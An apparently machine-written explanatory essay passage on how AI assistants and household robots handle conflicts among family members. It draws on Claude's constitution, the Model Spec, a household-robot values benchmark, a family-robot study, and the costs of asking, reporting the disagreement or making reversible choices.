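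Both documents in effect treat a business as one principal, because "developer" and "operator" are roles in a conversation, filled by whoever writes the standing instructions. If the smart home manufacturer's legal department and privacy team disagree, the model sees only the instructions it is given. Under the constitution, Claude should lean towards the more cautious of two conflicting operator instructions. This rule helps little here, because each department would call its own policy the more cautious one.

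Claude's constitution lets an operator tell Claude how to prioritise several users. The operator can also give one user authority over a project's design and another authority over its resources. The maker of a family assistant could likewise let Ruth decide about health and Daniel about school. Because the constitution leaves these divisions to the operator, a family depends on the company to offer the option.

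The Model Spec has one level for users, and when two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one replaces the earlier one. This makes sense for one person who changes their mind. If two parents shared a conversation, the rule applied literally would let whoever typed last win, much as English law does for everyday decisions that either parent may make alone.

### Household robots

A robot in a family home has to choose among actions that affect several people, often without any instruction. *Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) presents a benchmark of 8,707 such situations. In one, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman is crouching and crying, and the robot can mop the floor or try to comfort her.

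The situations are synthetic household scenes. Han and colleagues had language models write each one around the details of a real respondent to the World Values Survey, using respondents from 64 countries. They first tried giving the models a full list of household members, but the resulting scenes were unnatural and sometimes contained made-up relatives or changed people's ages. Each scene has a list of stakeholders that names each affected person separately and excludes institutions, so it can include neither "the family" nor a manufacturer, though it does include the robot.

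For each possible action, a language model then wrote every stakeholder's likely reaction and labelled it supportive, opposed, mixed or neutral. To this point, the benchmark treats family members as separate people who may disagree. But the next step assigns each action the one value it most prioritises, such as safety or privacy, and the scoring uses only these values.

Suppose a parent wants the robot to go into a teenager's room to check on a strange noise, and the teenager wants it to stay out. The score would count entering as choosing safety over privacy, and would do the same if the teenager were worried about the noise and the parent wanted to be left alone. A robot that always sided with the parents could therefore get the same score as one that treated everyone evenly. The construction data includes the stances, so a researcher could check whom a robot tends to favour, but the answer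 would depend on a language model's guesses about how people would react.

Han and colleagues tested ten fairly small models that robotics researchers use. By default, the models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines over privacy and the protection of sensitive information. The researchers then told the models which value to put first. When that value differed from the one behind a model's default choice, the model picked a suitable action only 13.4 to 24.6 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent for random choice. Even when a model correctly identified which value each action served, it picked a suitable action in fewer than 30 per cent of cases.

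A family that agreed to put privacy first might therefore see no change in its robot's behaviour. But Han and colleagues raised one model's accuracy in these conflicting cases from 18 to 78 per cent by training it on part of the benchmark. The test did not include the large commercial models, which may follow such instructions better.

Robots in real homes have so far dealt with smaller disputes. In the study by Xu and colleagues, one family asked the robot to suggest that two children do their homework separately if it found them working together. One evening it found them grumpy and arguing and made the suggestion, which their parent thought was well judged. In other family arguments, the same robot tried telling a joke. The homework suggestion worked without any model of which child was right, and the children could ignore it without consequence.

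### Asking, reporting the split and keeping options open

An assistant that notices a disagreement can ask the users what to do, tell them how they differ, or choose an action it can undo later. Each option takes time or requires giving something up, and these drawbacks grow as a deadline approaches.

Ruth and Daniel are choosing a summer activity, and the grandparents are no longer available. Ruth prefers the sailing camp and Daniel the day camp. The sailing camp has the higher total, 12 points to 11, but the day camp has the higher minimum. Suppose the assistant would otherwise book the day camp, but could first ask the parents which rule they prefer. If both would choose the higher total, asking gains one point when they reply in time, and loses eleven when they reply too late and miss both places. Judged by total points, asking is worthwhile only if the chance of a late reply is below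 one in twelve, or about 8 per cent.

That condition is easy to meet with a week to spare, but probably not with ten minutes. The calculation leaves out the value of having a say, which may matter more to Daniel than gaining or losing a point. It also assumes that both parents answer. If only Ruth does, the assistant learns nothing new, because it already knew which camp she wants.

Reporting the split takes less time because nobody has to reply. It is most useful when the assistant describes results instead of naming rules, for example by saying that the sailing camp has the higher total but Daniel would be unhappy with it. This gives the parents something to discuss and may show them that the assistant has misread a rating. It also tells Ruth what Daniel said, which he may have wanted to tell her himself. If there is no time to report before the deadline, the assistant can act first and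 report afterwards. Daniel then has no say in this booking, but he can object to how the assistant will make the next one.

A reversible choice allows time for the other two approaches. The assistant could book the day camp if cancellation is free, or hold places at both camps and forfeit a deposit, to avoid deciding between the parents today. Provisional choices tend to become permanent, however. Once the child has told a friend about the day camp, cancelling could disappoint the child even if it is free. An assistant should give such a choice an end date and remind both parents before it passes.

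Doing nothing can be irreversible, though people often assume otherwise. In the marijuana case, if the teenager is in no danger, the house can wait an hour and still tell the parents, whereas it can't undo telling them. But when the mother with dementia has walked out at two in the morning and her children disagree about whom to alert, neither waiting nor calling someone can be undone. If there is no time to ask, the system should compare the harm each mistake would do. An embarrassing call to a neighbour is much better than a night outdoors, and even the child who values discretion would presumably accept that.

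Families can avoid some of these problems by agreeing on a rule before a dispute arises, when neither parent knows whom it will favour. Du's models nearly always followed an instruction about who should choose, but the instruction came in the same message as the ratings. Yang and colleagues found that models became worse at keeping information private in longer conversations, and they recommend checks outside the model instead of relying on the prompt alone. Ordinary software could likewise apply the rule about the camps. It would wait until it had recorded an answer from each parent and, if one was still missing 15 minutes before the deadline, book the camp they had agreed on as the fallback.
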